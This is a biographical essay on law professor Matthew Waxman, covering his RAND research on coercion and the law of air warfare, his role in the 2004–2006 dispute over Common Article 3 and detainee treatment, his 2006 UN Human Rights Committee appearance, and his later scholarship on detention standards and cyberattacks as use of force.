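# Matthew Waxman: From US National Security Posts to Columbia Law School and Autonomous Weapons

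## Education, early research and first White House post

Matthew Waxman is an American law professor at Columbia Law School who held national security posts in the White House, the Defense Department and the State Department under President George W. Bush. From 2012, he and Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, argued that the existing laws of war should govern autonomous weapons (those that can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator once activated) and that states should not ban them by treaty. His background is part of the reason to read him on the subject, because he had studied the law of bombing for the US Air Force and then dealt with the laws of war as an official well before he wrote about autonomous weapons.

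### Yale, London and RAND

Waxman graduated summa cum laude from Yale College in 1994 with a degree in political science and international studies, according to an older version of his Columbia Law School faculty profile, *Matthew C. Waxman*. He then spent a year on a Fulbright scholarship in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. He studied military history and strategy there, according to Texas National Security Review's *Matthew C. Waxman*. In early 1997, the journal *Strategic Review* published his article on how coalitions limit coercive diplomacy. He received his law degree from Yale in 1999.

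He also worked as a defense analyst at RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US military. Analysts there typically work in teams to study a military sponsor's question and write a report with recommendations. His biographies give no dates for the job, but several of his RAND reports came out in 1999 and 2000, so he did at least some of the work close to his time at law school.

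### Why a stronger country's threats fail

He did much of this early writing with Daniel Byman, a political scientist and RAND colleague. They wrote about coercion, which means getting an opponent to change course by threatening force or using a limited amount of it, without having to defeat the opponent outright. The United States had no military rival after the Soviet collapse, yet weaker governments kept defying its ultimatums. In *The Dynamics of Coercion*, Byman and Waxman (2002) tried to explain why some of these threats worked and others did not.

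An earlier RAND report, *Air Power as a Coercive Instrument*, which the two men wrote with Eric Larson in 1999, gives three conditions that make success more likely. The first is what strategists call escalation dominance, where the coercer can keep making things worse for an opponent who has no way to respond. The second is the ability to block the opponent's military plan for winning, so that holding out gains nothing. The third is the ability to worsen another danger the opponent faces, such as unrest at home or the threat from a hostile neighbor.

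In *Confronting Iraq* (2000), Byman and Waxman examined the many American attempts to coerce Saddam Hussein after the 1991 Gulf War and found that Baghdad had repeatedly compromised under pressure. According to RAND's summary of the study, pressure worked when it threatened Saddam's relationship with his power base, the people whose support kept him in office. That fits the third condition, since air strikes mattered less for what they destroyed than for the trouble they could cause among his supporters. The success was modest, however, because Iraq gave in on particular demands but remained hostile throughout.

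The 2002 book attributes much of the failure of American coercion to the way the United States practices it. The country often works through coalitions, whose members have their own limits, and its leaders worry about public opinion at home. Opponents can see both weaknesses and plan to exploit them. They do not have to match American firepower if they can use American casualties or civilian deaths to build political opposition to the use of force until Washington or one of its allies gives up. The Somali warlord Mohammed Farah Aideed reportedly told an American envoy much the same thing, citing Vietnam and Lebanon as his models.

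### The law of bombing a city

Civilian deaths also connect this work on strategy to law. The law of armed conflict, also called the laws of war or international humanitarian law, governs how parties may fight wars and how they must treat the people caught up in them. It comes from treaties, chiefly the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and from custom, meaning practice that states have come to accept as binding. *Aerospace Operations in Urban Environments* (Vick, Stillion and colleagues, 2000), a RAND report that Waxman co-wrote with six others, briefly explains how these rules apply to air attacks.

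The two main rules are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In the report's textbook case, a single sniper is shooting at troops from the roof of a hospital. He is a lawful target, but the troops may not demolish the hospital to get him.

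In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, rebels in a civil war run a command post from the ground floor of an apartment block where 120 civilians live. The principle of distinction allows the government's air force to target the post but not the residents. Planners expect that a large bomb would bring down the whole block and kill 90 residents, while a small guided bomb, dropped at midday when most people are out, would kill about 4. If the rebels are going to move the post the next day anyway, the large bomb would kill 90 people to cause one day of confusion, which looks plainly excessive, and the small one is much easier to defend. If destroying the post would stop an assault due that night, the military advantage is larger and the judgment on both bombs may shift. Nobody can say exactly how far, because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify.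 Vick and colleagues concede that the proportionality rule's precise meaning "remains elusive", partly because both quantities are hard to measure. Planners are responsible for what they could know beforehand, so if 30 visitors happened to be in the building and no reasonable check would have found them, their deaths do not by themselves make the attack unlawful.

Now suppose that government soldiers reach the building and capture two wounded radio operators. The legal question shifts from whom the soldiers may attack to how they must treat their captives. Common Article 3, which appears in all four 1949 Geneva Conventions, sets a minimum standard of treatment and bans cruel, humiliating and degrading treatment. Its text covers armed conflicts "not of an international character", such as this civil war, and protects people who are taking no active part in the fighting, including fighters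 who have surrendered or are out of action because of wounds or capture. Prisoners of war in a conflict between states have many more rights. Waxman's fight inside the Pentagon in 2005 would center on this article.

The targeting rules are harder to apply in cities than in the invented case. In February 1991 American aircraft destroyed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which US intelligence had identified as a command center. Families of government officials were in the upper levels, and dozens of civilians died. After that, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, had to approve every target in Baghdad. The restriction came from fear of a public backlash. Vick and colleagues think this fear was misplaced, at least with regard to American opinion. When a *USA Today* poll asked whether the bombing had changed people's support for the war, 14 percent said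 it had, 38 percent reported no change and 41 percent said they now supported the war more.

Electricity poses a different problem because the same lines serve air defenses and hospitals. American planners in 1991 wanted to cut the power to Iraq's military, and they tried to spare the equipment that would take longest to rebuild so that the harm to civilians would not long outlast the war. They also intended some of the civilian hardship to put pressure on the regime. The loss of power disrupted sewage, irrigation and medical care, and disease spread. Some postwar studies put the resulting civilian deaths at perhaps more than 100,000, although sanctions and the Iraqi government's choices about resources contributed to the long-term effects. Whether such deaths belong in the proportionality calculation is disputed. The US military counted only direct deaths and injuries, so a strike on a power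 plant that killed nobody that day could pass, even if it would fail badly under the view that long-term effects should also count.

A similar dispute concerned the choice of weapon. Some scholars and human rights organizations held that an attacker must always use the means that carries the least risk to civilians, which would oblige American forces to use precision-guided weapons against every urban target. The US military almost always used them but denied that the law required it. *International Law and the Politics of Urban Air Operations* (Waxman, 2000), an 80-page study he wrote alone, argues that new technology may make air power more precise but may also bring new constraints. The dispute helps explain this thesis, because people will question a strike on a whole building once an air force can hit a single room.

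The team report's legal chapter is unsigned, but Waxman probably wrote it or supplied most of it. Its opening pages share whole phrases with the publisher's synopsis of his solo study, as Blackwell's prints it, and RAND published both works in the same year for the same sponsor, the Air Force. The chapter also cites "Defeating US Coercion", an article he wrote with Byman, in discussing opponents who exploit the law.

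That part of the chapter connects his two subjects. The law also requires defenders to try to keep military objects away from civilians, and forbids them to use civilians as shields. In Lebanon in 1982, Palestinian forces put artillery and anti-aircraft guns on top of hospitals and religious buildings, and Israel's strict rules on when its forces could fire often kept those guns safe. Even when a defender breaks the law this way, the attacker must still follow the proportionality rule, so the side that cares more about the rules bears more of the burden. The chapter treats compliance as helping to sustain the public and allied support that makes an operation possible, and does not conclude that the United States should loosen its standards.

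Vick and colleagues also warned the Air Force, their sponsor, that extreme sensitivity to American casualties may lead to weapon choices that arguably fall short of what the law requires. Pilots who fly higher are safer but see less, and over Kosovo in 1999 that led to attacks on civilian vehicles that crews had mistaken for enemy ones.

The report also touches on autonomous weapons, the subject for which Waxman later became known. It says that, in the limited operations under study, software was unlikely to classify people, vehicles and weapons reliably enough to fire on them automatically. It predicts that at least one human decision-maker would stay "in the loop between sensor and shooter" because of technical limits and political worry about civilian deaths, but does not claim that the law requires a human. Because the report has seven authors, the passage is weak evidence of what Waxman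 personally thought in 2000.

### Two clerkships and the National Security Council

After law school, Waxman clerked for Judge Joel Flaum of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and Justice David Souter of the Supreme Court, according to his current Columbia Law School profile, *Matthew C. Waxman*. A clerkship usually lasts a year. Supreme Court clerks read the petitions that ask the Court to take a case and write memos on whether it should. For the cases it does take, they research the law, help their justice prepare for oral argument and work on drafts of opinions.

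Souter served on the Court from 1990 to 2009 and had more than 75 clerks, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Justice David H. Souter Remembered*. Some have credited him with a lasting influence, including Furman (2025), who wrote in *Tributes to Justice Souter* that his clerkship year shaped how he approaches the law and his work as a judge. Waxman's biographies list the clerkship but include no similar statement, so there is no good reason to trace his views on war to Souter.

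In 2001 he joined the staff of the National Security Council under Condoleezza Rice, the national security advisor. The council advises the president on foreign and defense policy and coordinates the departments' work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Matthew C. Waxman* lists two jobs from this period: director for contingency planning and international justice, and executive assistant to the national security advisor. The list appears to run backward in time, which would make the assistant's job the earlier one. An executive assistant in such an office is junior but sees much of its work, typically managing the flow of papers and meetings and following up on decisions.

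His biographies do not explain the director's title. In government usage, contingency planning means working out before a crisis which agency would do what, including who would send troops, look after refugees and pay. International justice ordinarily means the courts that try war crimes and genocide. In those years the main ones were the United Nations tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda and the new International Criminal Court, which the Bush administration formally refused to join in May 2002. We can only guess how much of this work Waxman handled.

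Columbia Law School says only that Waxman was involved in the response to September 11 as a council aide, and does not connect him with any particular decision. He stayed at the council until 2003. *The Dynamics of Coercion* came out in 2002, the year before the United States stopped trying to coerce Saddam Hussein and invaded Iraq.

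## The dispute over detainee treatment, 2004 to 2006

Waxman later tried to change a policy that President Bush set in February 2002, when Waxman was on the National Security Council staff. Bush decided that captured members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban would not have the rights of prisoners of war, and that Common Article 3, the Geneva Conventions' minimum standard of treatment, did not apply to them. The administration's lawyers took the article's phrase "not of an international character" to mean civil wars only, which left out a fight against a terrorist group operating across borders.

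Bush set his own standard instead. *Detainee Policy Sharply Divides Bush Officials* (Golden and Schmitt, 2005) quotes his 2002 order that the military treat detainees humanely and, "to the extent appropriate and consistent with military necessity", in line with the principles of Geneva. For example, Common Article 3 would prohibit an interrogator from making a prisoner stand naked in front of guards before questioning if this was cruel, humiliating or degrading, regardless of the army's need for information. Under Bush's order, a lawyer could admit that the practice violated the principles of Geneva and still defend it as humane and militarily necessary.

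In April 2004, news organizations published photographs of American soldiers abusing and sexually humiliating prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad. The administration accepted that the Geneva Conventions applied in Iraq, so the 2002 order did not excuse the abuse, but the scandal drew attention to American detention policy everywhere. At a June briefing on newly released policy documents, the White House (2004) said the president's policies were narrower than his lawyers had advised and consistent with the country's treaty obligations.

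### The detainee affairs post

The Pentagon responded to Abu Ghraib in part by creating the office of Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Detainee Affairs. Waxman was the first to hold the post, which he took up in July 2004, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper, and he became Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's chief adviser on detainees.

Waxman's job included dealing with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which visits wartime prisoners and reports its findings confidentially to the government holding them. He also negotiated with foreign governments. The United States wanted to send many Guantánamo prisoners home, but only if their governments promised not to torture them and to keep them from returning to terrorism. Some governments wanted their citizens back but would not give these guarantees. Waxman traveled to Saudi Arabia to discuss Saudi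 prisoners, and he mentioned the option of sending men to third countries.

He also helped run the review that followed the scandal. A dozen major investigations had produced 442 recommendations, on subjects ranging from the legal basis for detention to the handling of the Koran and the locks on cell doors. Waxman co-chaired the council that reviewed them with two generals, one from the Army's military police and one from the Joint Staff. All three had to sign off before the council could close a recommendation, either because the military had made the change or because it had found the change unnecessary.

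### The England–Zelikow memorandum

The largest question was the one Bush had decided in 2002. In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, recommended that the United States and its allies agree on a common approach to captured terrorists, drawing on Common Article 3. The administration did not accept this. But Zelikow (2009) told a Senate subcommittee, in *Statement of Philip Zelikow*, that by June 2005 Bush wanted to look at alternatives. Philip Zelikow had been the commission's executive director and in 2005 was counselor of the State Department, a general adviser to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice.

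That month Zelikow and Gordon England, the acting deputy secretary of defense, wrote a joint paper proposing that the president change the whole system in a single announcement. Waxman helped England with it, and John Bellinger, Rice's legal adviser, helped Zelikow. Nobody has identified which passages Waxman wrote, so the paper is better evidence of which side he was on than of his reasoning.

The text, reproduced in History News Network's *Big Bang*, proposed that the United States accept Common Article 3 "as a matter of policy" while a presidential board worked out a permanent system with Congress and the allies. Guantánamo would close, and the remaining prisoners would move to a facility in the United States. Prisoners whom the CIA was holding in secret, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the chief planner of the September 11 attacks, would go before military commissions. England and Zelikow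 wanted to reserve these special military courts for major war criminals and stop using them for minor figures.

The proposal was more cautious than this list suggests. England and Zelikow called the practical effect of the new standard "relatively modest", because American forces in Iraq were already applying similar rules. They also allowed for a period of special interrogation after capture, "measured in days or weeks, not months or years", before a prisoner moved into the regular detention system and the new standard took effect. Common Article 3 has no such waiting period. The paper describes the early questioning as humane but calls the later system "less coercive", which implies that interrogators could apply more pressure at the start.

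Golden (2006), in *Detainee Memo Created Divide in White House*, cites officials who said that the paper's drafters wanted more support from allies and less interference from American courts, and were not arguing from legal obligation. The text largely supports this account. The drafters predicted that judges would stop feeling they had to "fill a legal vacuum" once they saw a familiar framework to which courts had traditionally deferred. But they also accepted that the change might mean losing some intelligence, and thought this was worth it to preserve "our common, fundamental values". They were writing for a president who had already rejected the legal argument, so their choice of practical reasons is weak evidence of whether they privately thought the article was binding.

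Rice liked the paper and forwarded it to the National Security Council's staff, but Rumsfeld disliked it. Zelikow testified that Rumsfeld said it did not represent his department's views and named a different official to represent him on these issues. Officials told Golden that Rumsfeld was angry, mainly because England had worked with outsiders without permission, and that his aides collected copies of the paper and shredded some of them. A Pentagon spokesman denied that Rumsfeld had been angry or that anyone had been ordered to destroy documents. The government went back to handling the issues one at a time.

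### Defending the policy in public

Meanwhile, Waxman defended the existing policy in public. On June 24, 2005, within weeks of helping with the paper, he told military analysts visiting Guantánamo that the prisoners were enemy combatants whom the United States could hold until hostilities ended. He said they did not qualify as prisoners of war and repeated the 2002 standard of humane treatment, including its reference to military necessity.

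He made a fuller case to Arab journalists at the American embassy in London later that year. Guantánamo then held about 500 men from 36 countries, and some 250 others had left. Waxman said that interrogations there were still producing information that prevented attacks, and that the United States did not want to be "the world's warden" or to hold anyone longer than necessary. When the journalists asked about a hunger strike by 85 prisoners, he said some of the strikers wanted publicity. He also cited an al-Qaeda manual, found in Manchester, with instructions for captured members to claim they had been tortured. The manual was a reason to check such claims, but it could not show that any particular claim was false, and the Pentagon's own investigations had confirmed some abuse.

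These statements do not necessarily contradict his work inside the government. The England–Zelikow paper would also have kept dangerous prisoners in custody without criminal trials, and someone can consider such detention legitimate while wanting stricter rules on treatment. On the treatment standard, though, he was publicly presenting a policy that he was privately trying to replace. Officials in his position are expected to do that, so the London and Guantánamo remarks are poor evidence of his own beliefs.

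### Common Article 3 and Directive 2310

After Rumsfeld rejected the broad initiative, England and Waxman pursued its central idea more narrowly, through Directive 2310, the Pentagon's core policy document on the care and treatment of detainees. The directive did not list permitted interrogation techniques, but every lower-level rule had to conform to it, so its wording would influence what soldiers could do in interrogations. A second directive, on interrogation, and a nearly complete Army interrogation manual of about 200 pages were on hold until it was settled. Directive 2310 would not cover prisoners in CIA custody.

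Defense Department lawyers had begun revising the directive in late 2004. In late August 2005, England called a meeting of senior military officers and lawyers to discuss putting Common Article 3 into it. Several people spoke in favor, including Major General Thomas Romig, the Army's top uniformed lawyer. England then asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported including the article except Stephen Cambone, the under secretary for intelligence, and William Haynes, the department's general counsel. Their positions gave their opposition extra weight, and the vote was not binding because the decision was Rumsfeld's.

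A draft of about 12 pages began to circulate in mid-September. Waxman's office and military lawyers had written it, taking the treatment rules directly from Common Article 3. David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel and an architect of the original policy, then summoned Waxman to brief him and Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby. The meeting went badly. A Defense Department official told Golden and Schmitt that Waxman "left bruised and bloody", a description a Pentagon spokesman called "certainly an exaggeration". Golden and Schmitt also heard about the meeting from two officials who had learned of it secondhand. It is uncertain how harsh the language was, but Addington's objections are clearer.

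He considered the article's terms too vague because it forbids "outrages upon personal dignity", and people in different countries may disagree about what those are. One official who shared this concern said some Muslims might find it humiliating for a woman to question a man at all. The opponents also thought the article would restrict the government's actions against terrorists without satisfying America's critics. They argued that the Pentagon should not bring back a standard Bush had considered and rejected in 2002.

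The vagueness objection is partly valid, since soldiers need to know in advance what they may do. But the 2002 order was no clearer, because "humanely" is also open to interpretation and the order raised the question of what military necessity allowed. The Army could use its manual to turn either standard into specific rules.

Supporters could point to Iraq in response to the concern about lost flexibility. Zelikow testified that by 2005 a military program there was questioning al-Qaeda prisoners under basic international standards, often under time pressure, and that the officers in charge thought it worked. The officers were judging their own program, and Zelikow was an advocate of the change, but they at least had experience with the same enemy. Supporters also thought that allies might withhold intelligence if they feared becoming complicit in harsh treatment.

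They answered the argument from Bush's decision by saying that the draft adopted the article as policy, not as law. The draft did not change his conclusion that the article did not legally apply, and nothing in the quoted part of his order forbids treating prisoners better than the order requires. Still, the opponents had reason to see the draft as a reversal, because Bush had chosen a standard with an exception for military necessity and the draft would have removed that exception.

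At the time, the federal war crimes statute made any violation of Common Article 3 a felony, punishable by up to life in prison. Officials could consider themselves safe from this part of the statute as long as the article did not apply, and a directive adopting it might make it harder to argue that it didn't. But keeping the article out of the directive offered limited protection, because if a court held that the article applied, officials could face prosecution regardless of the Pentagon's own rules.

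In early November 2005, Golden and Schmitt reported that Rumsfeld had still not decided the matter. He did not adopt the draft, and the argument over the directive continued for most of another year.

### Congress, the Supreme Court and the 2006 directive

Senator John McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner of war in Vietnam, proposed a ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody. The Senate approved it 90 to 9 in October 2005, over Cheney's opposition. On December 5, Rice announced that the same standard would apply to all American agencies everywhere, and on December 30 Bush signed McCain's ban into law as part of the Detainee Treatment Act. The act also limited military interrogators to the techniques in the Army manual.

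The act used words similar to those of Common Article 3 but tied their meaning to protections in the US Constitution, so it did not put the article itself into force. Justice Department lawyers had already concluded in a secret opinion of May 2005 that the CIA's full interrogation program, including waterboarding, would satisfy such a standard. McCain's supporters thought they had banned the methods that these lawyers considered lawful. Addington had complained about vague terms, but officials could also use the vagueness to permit harsh treatment.

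The Supreme Court settled the question in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* on June 29, 2006, ruling that Common Article 3 applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. Salim Hamdan, who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, was challenging his trial before a military commission at Guantánamo, and the Court ruled that the commission could not proceed. It read the article's phrase "not of an international character" as covering any conflict that is not between nations, including a war between a country and a terrorist group. The ruling made prosecution under the war crimes statute a real risk.

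On July 7, England instructed the Defense Department to make sure its policies and practices complied with the article. The new Directive 2310, issued in September, requires the military to apply Common Article 3 as a minimum "without regard to a detainee's legal status". Cully Stimson, who now held Waxman's old post, told reporters that the department had never before set a minimum standard for all detainees, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. On September 6, Bush announced that he was moving the CIA's remaining 14 secret prisoners to Guantánamo for trial and set the goal of eventually closing the prison there.

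Waxman had moved to the State Department by then. The directive contained what he had asked for, mainly because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Hamdan*. Nearly everyone at the August 2005 meeting had supported his side, but the policy had not changed. The Pentagon adopted the standard within ten weeks of *Hamdan*, which made it law, and many officials told Golden that the ruling was the most important factor in forcing a new approach. Congress was responsible for the separate ban in the Detainee Treatment Act, although the fight inside the administration may have made Rice's announcement easier.

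The earlier work probably affected how the government responded. Military lawyers already supported the article and had drafted a directive around it, so the Pentagon had a draft to work from. Bush's September decisions also went beyond *Hamdan*, which did not require him to bring the CIA's prisoners out of secret detention or to make closing Guantánamo a goal. The June 2005 paper had recommended both. Zelikow gives much of the credit to Rice, who kept pressing for these changes. Waxman's share is hard to separate from those of Rice, England, Bellinger and Zelikow.

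### Policy Planning and the Geneva hearing

At the State Department, Waxman was principal deputy director, and for a time acting director, of the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary on long-range strategy. It is unclear whether the dispute over the directive led to his move, but he now worked under Rice, who had wanted the same changes.

In July 2006, less than three weeks after *Hamdan*, Waxman led the American delegation to a hearing of the UN Human Rights Committee in Geneva. The committee's independent experts monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects rights such as free speech, a fair trial and freedom from torture. The United States had not appeared before the committee for 11 years, and its report was seven years late.

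Waxman's main position was that the United States had no duties under the treaty toward people it held abroad. The treaty's second article obliges each state to protect everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and Waxman (2006), in *Opening Statement by Matthew Waxman on the Report Concerning the International Covenant*, argued that both conditions must hold. He also relied on the negotiating history. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, then an American delegate, had proposed adding "within its territory" because she did not want the treaty to cover occupied Germany, Austria and Japan. The drafters adopted her amendment by 8 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Waxman said the law of armed conflict was the proper framework for questions about military operations overseas.

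The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary Record of the 2379th Meeting* (2006) shows that Walter Kälin, a Swiss member of the committee, disputed this. He said that the "and" could also mean "or", and that Roosevelt herself had thought troops abroad remained under their own country's jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice had twice agreed with the committee that the treaty can apply outside a state's territory. Kälin added that the committee had already taken this view when the United States joined, and that Washington had entered no reservation against it. Waxman's argument was stronger on the purpose of Roosevelt's amendment, while Kälin's was stronger on how courts and other bodies had interpreted the treaty since.

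Waxman also defended rendition, the American practice of sending terrorism suspects to other countries for detention or questioning. He called it essential to fighting terrorism and declined to discuss intelligence operations. He argued that the treaty did not regulate such transfers, but said the United States would not send anyone to a country where torture was "highly probable", in the summary record's translation. American officials usually described the test as "more likely than not". Under either wording, officials could still transfer a suspect if they estimated the risk of torture at one in three. Kälin said this standard fell short of what the treaty required.

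Waxman also said that the 2001 congressional authorization for the use of force had legally established an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and that the United States would keep its reservations to the treaty. One preserved the right to execute people for crimes committed as minors, although the Supreme Court had ruled such executions unconstitutional the year before. The other defined cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment by reference to the US Constitution, much as the Detainee Treatment Act did.

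Other members of the delegation also answered questions, and UN Geneva's summary, *Human Rights Committee Considers Report of the United States* (2006), usually does not identify the speaker. The delegation said that a country at war may hold enemy fighters until the conflict ends, and that Guantánamo kept them away from the battlefield and the American public. As head of the delegation, Waxman was responsible for these answers, whether or not he gave them himself.

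His one concession to the recent change in policy was to tell the committee that "sometimes course corrections are needed". *US Defends Rights Record* (MacInnis, 2006) connects his remarks with the administration's new position on the Geneva Conventions. He did not mention that he had argued for that correction a year earlier. His stance in Geneva was compatible with it, since Common Article 3 belongs to the law of armed conflict, and he could want the military to follow that law while denying that a human rights treaty also applied. But American officials had made the same territorial argument to the committee in 1995, so the hearing is better evidence of the government's position than of his own.

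The committee was not persuaded. Its chair, Christine Chanet, said it was difficult to have "a multilateral treaty and a unilateral interpretation". Later that month the committee called on the United States to close all secret detention facilities and let Guantánamo prisoners challenge their treatment in court, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *USA UN human rights experts concerned at counter terrorism measures*. The committee's recommendations were not legally binding.

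## Columbia Law School, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Hoover Institution

Waxman left government in 2007 and became a law professor at Columbia, where he still teaches. Columbia Law School's current biography gives 2008 as the year he joined, but an older version, published online as the America in the World Consortium's *Matthew Waxman*, gives 2007. He accepted the job in 2007 and probably started work in 2008, which would explain the two dates.

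Waxman was still an associate professor in 2011 and has since become the Liviu Librescu Professor of Law, a senior professorship funded by a donation. Librescu, an engineering professor and Holocaust survivor, died in the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting while holding his classroom door shut so that his students could escape.

### Teaching national security law

Waxman chairs Columbia's National Security Law Program, which runs courses and simulations and invites officials to talk about their work. He was previously faculty chair of the Roger Hertog Program on Law and National Security, apparently the same program under an earlier name. One visitor, Brigadier General Shane Reeves, described advising a commander in Iraq moments after a roadside bomb had killed a soldier. The commander wanted to strike a nearby car full of people, and Reeves had to tell him that the facts did not make a strike lawful.

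In 2008 Waxman helped create the JAG Scholars program, which brings lawyers from the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the military's legal service, to Columbia for a master's degree in law. They take classes with civilian students. Waxman wants them there so that a student with a theory about the Geneva Conventions has to discuss it with an officer who has applied the conventions on a combat tour.

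His current courses cover cybersecurity, constitutional war powers, and intelligence and surveillance law. He has also taught the law of the sea and a course on civil liberties and the response to terrorism. He used to co-chair the Cybersecurity Center at Columbia's Data Science Institute.

Waxman draws on his government service in his teaching. According to Columbia Law School's *Academic Focus*, he was a newly hired special assistant to Condoleezza Rice on September 11 and was in her office watching the television coverage after the first plane hit. He went with her to the Situation Room and then to the bunker under the White House, where she and Vice President Cheney discussed with President Bush by phone whether the Air Force should shoot down airliners that were still flying.

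### Outside affiliations

Waxman is an adjunct senior fellow for law and foreign policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, a membership organization and think tank based in New York. He held this part-time post by July 2008, and the council still lists him. He also writes for Lawfare, an online publication about national security law.

Waxman had joined the task force on national security and law at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University, by 2008 and was still a member in 2011. His membership has probably ended, since neither Columbia nor the Council on Foreign Relations lists Hoover among his current affiliations. Hoover published some of his later work, including an essay on autonomous weapons. The task force was later named for the Jean Perkins Foundation, and Hoover now has a working group on national security, technology and law that also bears the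 foundation's name. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Bush administration lawyer, chairs the group, whose subjects include autonomous weapons.

He helped found the Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare at West Point, the US Army's academy, and was a senior fellow there. Columbia describes the fellowship in the past tense, and the institute's page *Prof Matthew Waxman* lists him only as a 2019 Lieber Scholar and guest author. He edited *The Future Law of Armed Conflict* with Thomas Oakley, an Army lawyer who taught at West Point.

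Waxman also works as a senior advisor to WestExec Advisors, a Washington consulting firm founded by former Obama administration officials. The firm's profile of him, *Matthew Waxman*, does not name any clients he has advised. The Council on Foreign Relations also lists him as an advisor to a company called Kibu and a member of the international academic board of the Israel America Academic Exchange.

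The America in the World Consortium is a university network that trains students and young scholars for careers in foreign policy. Scholars from Duke, Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin launched it in 2018, according to the consortium's *Who We Are*. Columbia's National Security Law Program is an affiliate, and Waxman's connection seems to come from running that program. The consortium's profile of him lists his Columbia title but no title at the consortium.

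### How certain must a state be before it detains someone?

Waxman had worked on how the military should treat its prisoners during the 2005 dispute, and as a professor he turned to the question of whom it could hold. He published "The Smart Way to Shut Gitmo Down" in *The Washington Post* in October 2007, and in January 2009 he warned in *Foreign Policy* that closing Guantánamo was much harder than people thought. One difficulty was that the government still needed a rule for which terrorism suspects it could hold without a criminal trial, wherever it put them.

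Waxman (2008) wrote a working paper on such detention for a joint series by the Brookings Institution, Georgetown University and Hoover. A reviewer for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, thought a later essay by Waxman on the subject was more a road map than an answer to its two main questions, why to detain people and whom to detain.

In the *Columbia Law Review*, Waxman gave a more definite answer to the narrower question of how sure the government must be that it is holding the right person. Soldiers in a conventional war can usually recognize an enemy by his uniform. Al-Qaeda members do not wear one, so an army that captures suspects will also capture some innocent people. In June 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* that Guantánamo prisoners could challenge their detention in federal court, but it did not decide how sure the government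 had to be. *Detention as Targeting* (Waxman, 2008) proposed borrowing the standard from the rules on military attacks.

A commander who orders an air strike must take reasonable care to confirm that the target is lawful, but does not need the near certainty that a criminal court requires. Waxman applied the same idea to detention but adjusted it, because a pilot may have minutes to decide, whereas a government that has already captured someone can hold hearings and keep looking for evidence. He therefore recommended requiring more certainty the longer a person is held. He also wanted the government to compare procedures by how much they improve accuracy, and to be more open about how it makes these decisions.

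Suppose soldiers capture 100 men and estimate that 60 of them are fighters, without knowing which (the numbers are invented). Holding everyone would imprison 40 innocent men, while releasing them all would free 60 fighters. Under a rising standard, a 60 percent chance might be enough to hold each man for a few weeks while investigators check his story. They find that 50 of the men are each 90 percent likely to be fighters and the other 50 are each 30 percent likely.

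If the standard after a year is 80 percent, the army has to release the less suspicious group, which probably contains about 15 fighters and 35 innocent men. It keeps the other 50 men, about 5 of whom are innocent. If the standard eventually reaches 95 percent, the army must find better evidence or release them too, including about 45 fighters. The rule creates a real security risk, but a mistaken detention does more harm the longer it lasts, and the government has less excuse for weak evidence after three years than after three days.

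A serious objection is that the rules of war are the wrong starting point. Heymann (2011), a Harvard law professor and former deputy attorney general, argued that international terrorism neither fits neatly into ordinary law enforcement nor justifies the powers of a nation fighting a strong foreign enemy. Hafetz (2012), in *Military Detention in the "War on Terrorism"*, criticized the war approach for making an exceptional power normal. In a conventional war, an army can hold captured soldiers without trial partly because they will go home when the war ends, but a conflict with a terrorist network may have no clear end.

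Waxman does not really answer this in his article, because he asks how certain the state must be only "to the extent that" the law of war allows it to detain terrorists at all. In another 2008 article he called for moving beyond the divide between armed conflict and criminal law, so he was closer to Heymann than the targeting analogy suggests. A standard that rises over time also brings military detention nearer to criminal law. But it only reduces mistakes, and the government could still hold a man for decades without convicting him if the evidence against him met the standard.

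### When does a cyberattack count as force?

Waxman's best-known work on cyberattacks concerns the law on when states may use force against each other, which is separate from the rules on targeting and detention. The UN Charter, the United Nations' founding treaty, prohibits the threat or use of force in Article 2(4) and, in Article 51, preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Its drafters were thinking of armies in 1945, and it is unclear whether either article applies when a hacker working for a government damages another country's computers.

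Waxman (2010), in *Cyber-Attacks and the Use of Force*, which the *Yale Journal of International Law* published in 2011, begins with a hypothetical American plan to damage Iran's banking system and so put pressure on its nuclear program. The United States has four options, which it expects to have roughly the same economic effect. Waxman considers three ways to read the word "force", and they give different results:

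| American action | Force as armed violence | Force as coercion | Force as interference in another state's affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing banking facilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cutting Iranian banks off from the US financial system | No | Possibly | Probably not |
| Secretly flooding Iran with counterfeit money | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Hacking the banks and scrambling their data | No | Possibly | Yes |

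The United States and its main allies have long favored the first reading, which fits the Charter's wording best. Developing countries, often with Soviet support, wanted the prohibition to cover economic and political coercion, but it is hard to separate unlawful coercion from the everyday pressure states put on each other. The interference reading never won much support either.

By 2010 American officials and scholars were moving toward a test that counts a cyberattack as force if its consequences closely resemble those of a military attack. Hacking a power station so that it explodes would probably qualify. Shutting down the grid for two months is harder to classify, because nothing explodes but the blackout could cause a public health emergency. Some lawyers would require violent consequences, which would probably exclude the blackout. Others would count any attack on critical infrastructure,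 but they have to explain why economic sanctions that do as much damage are not force too.

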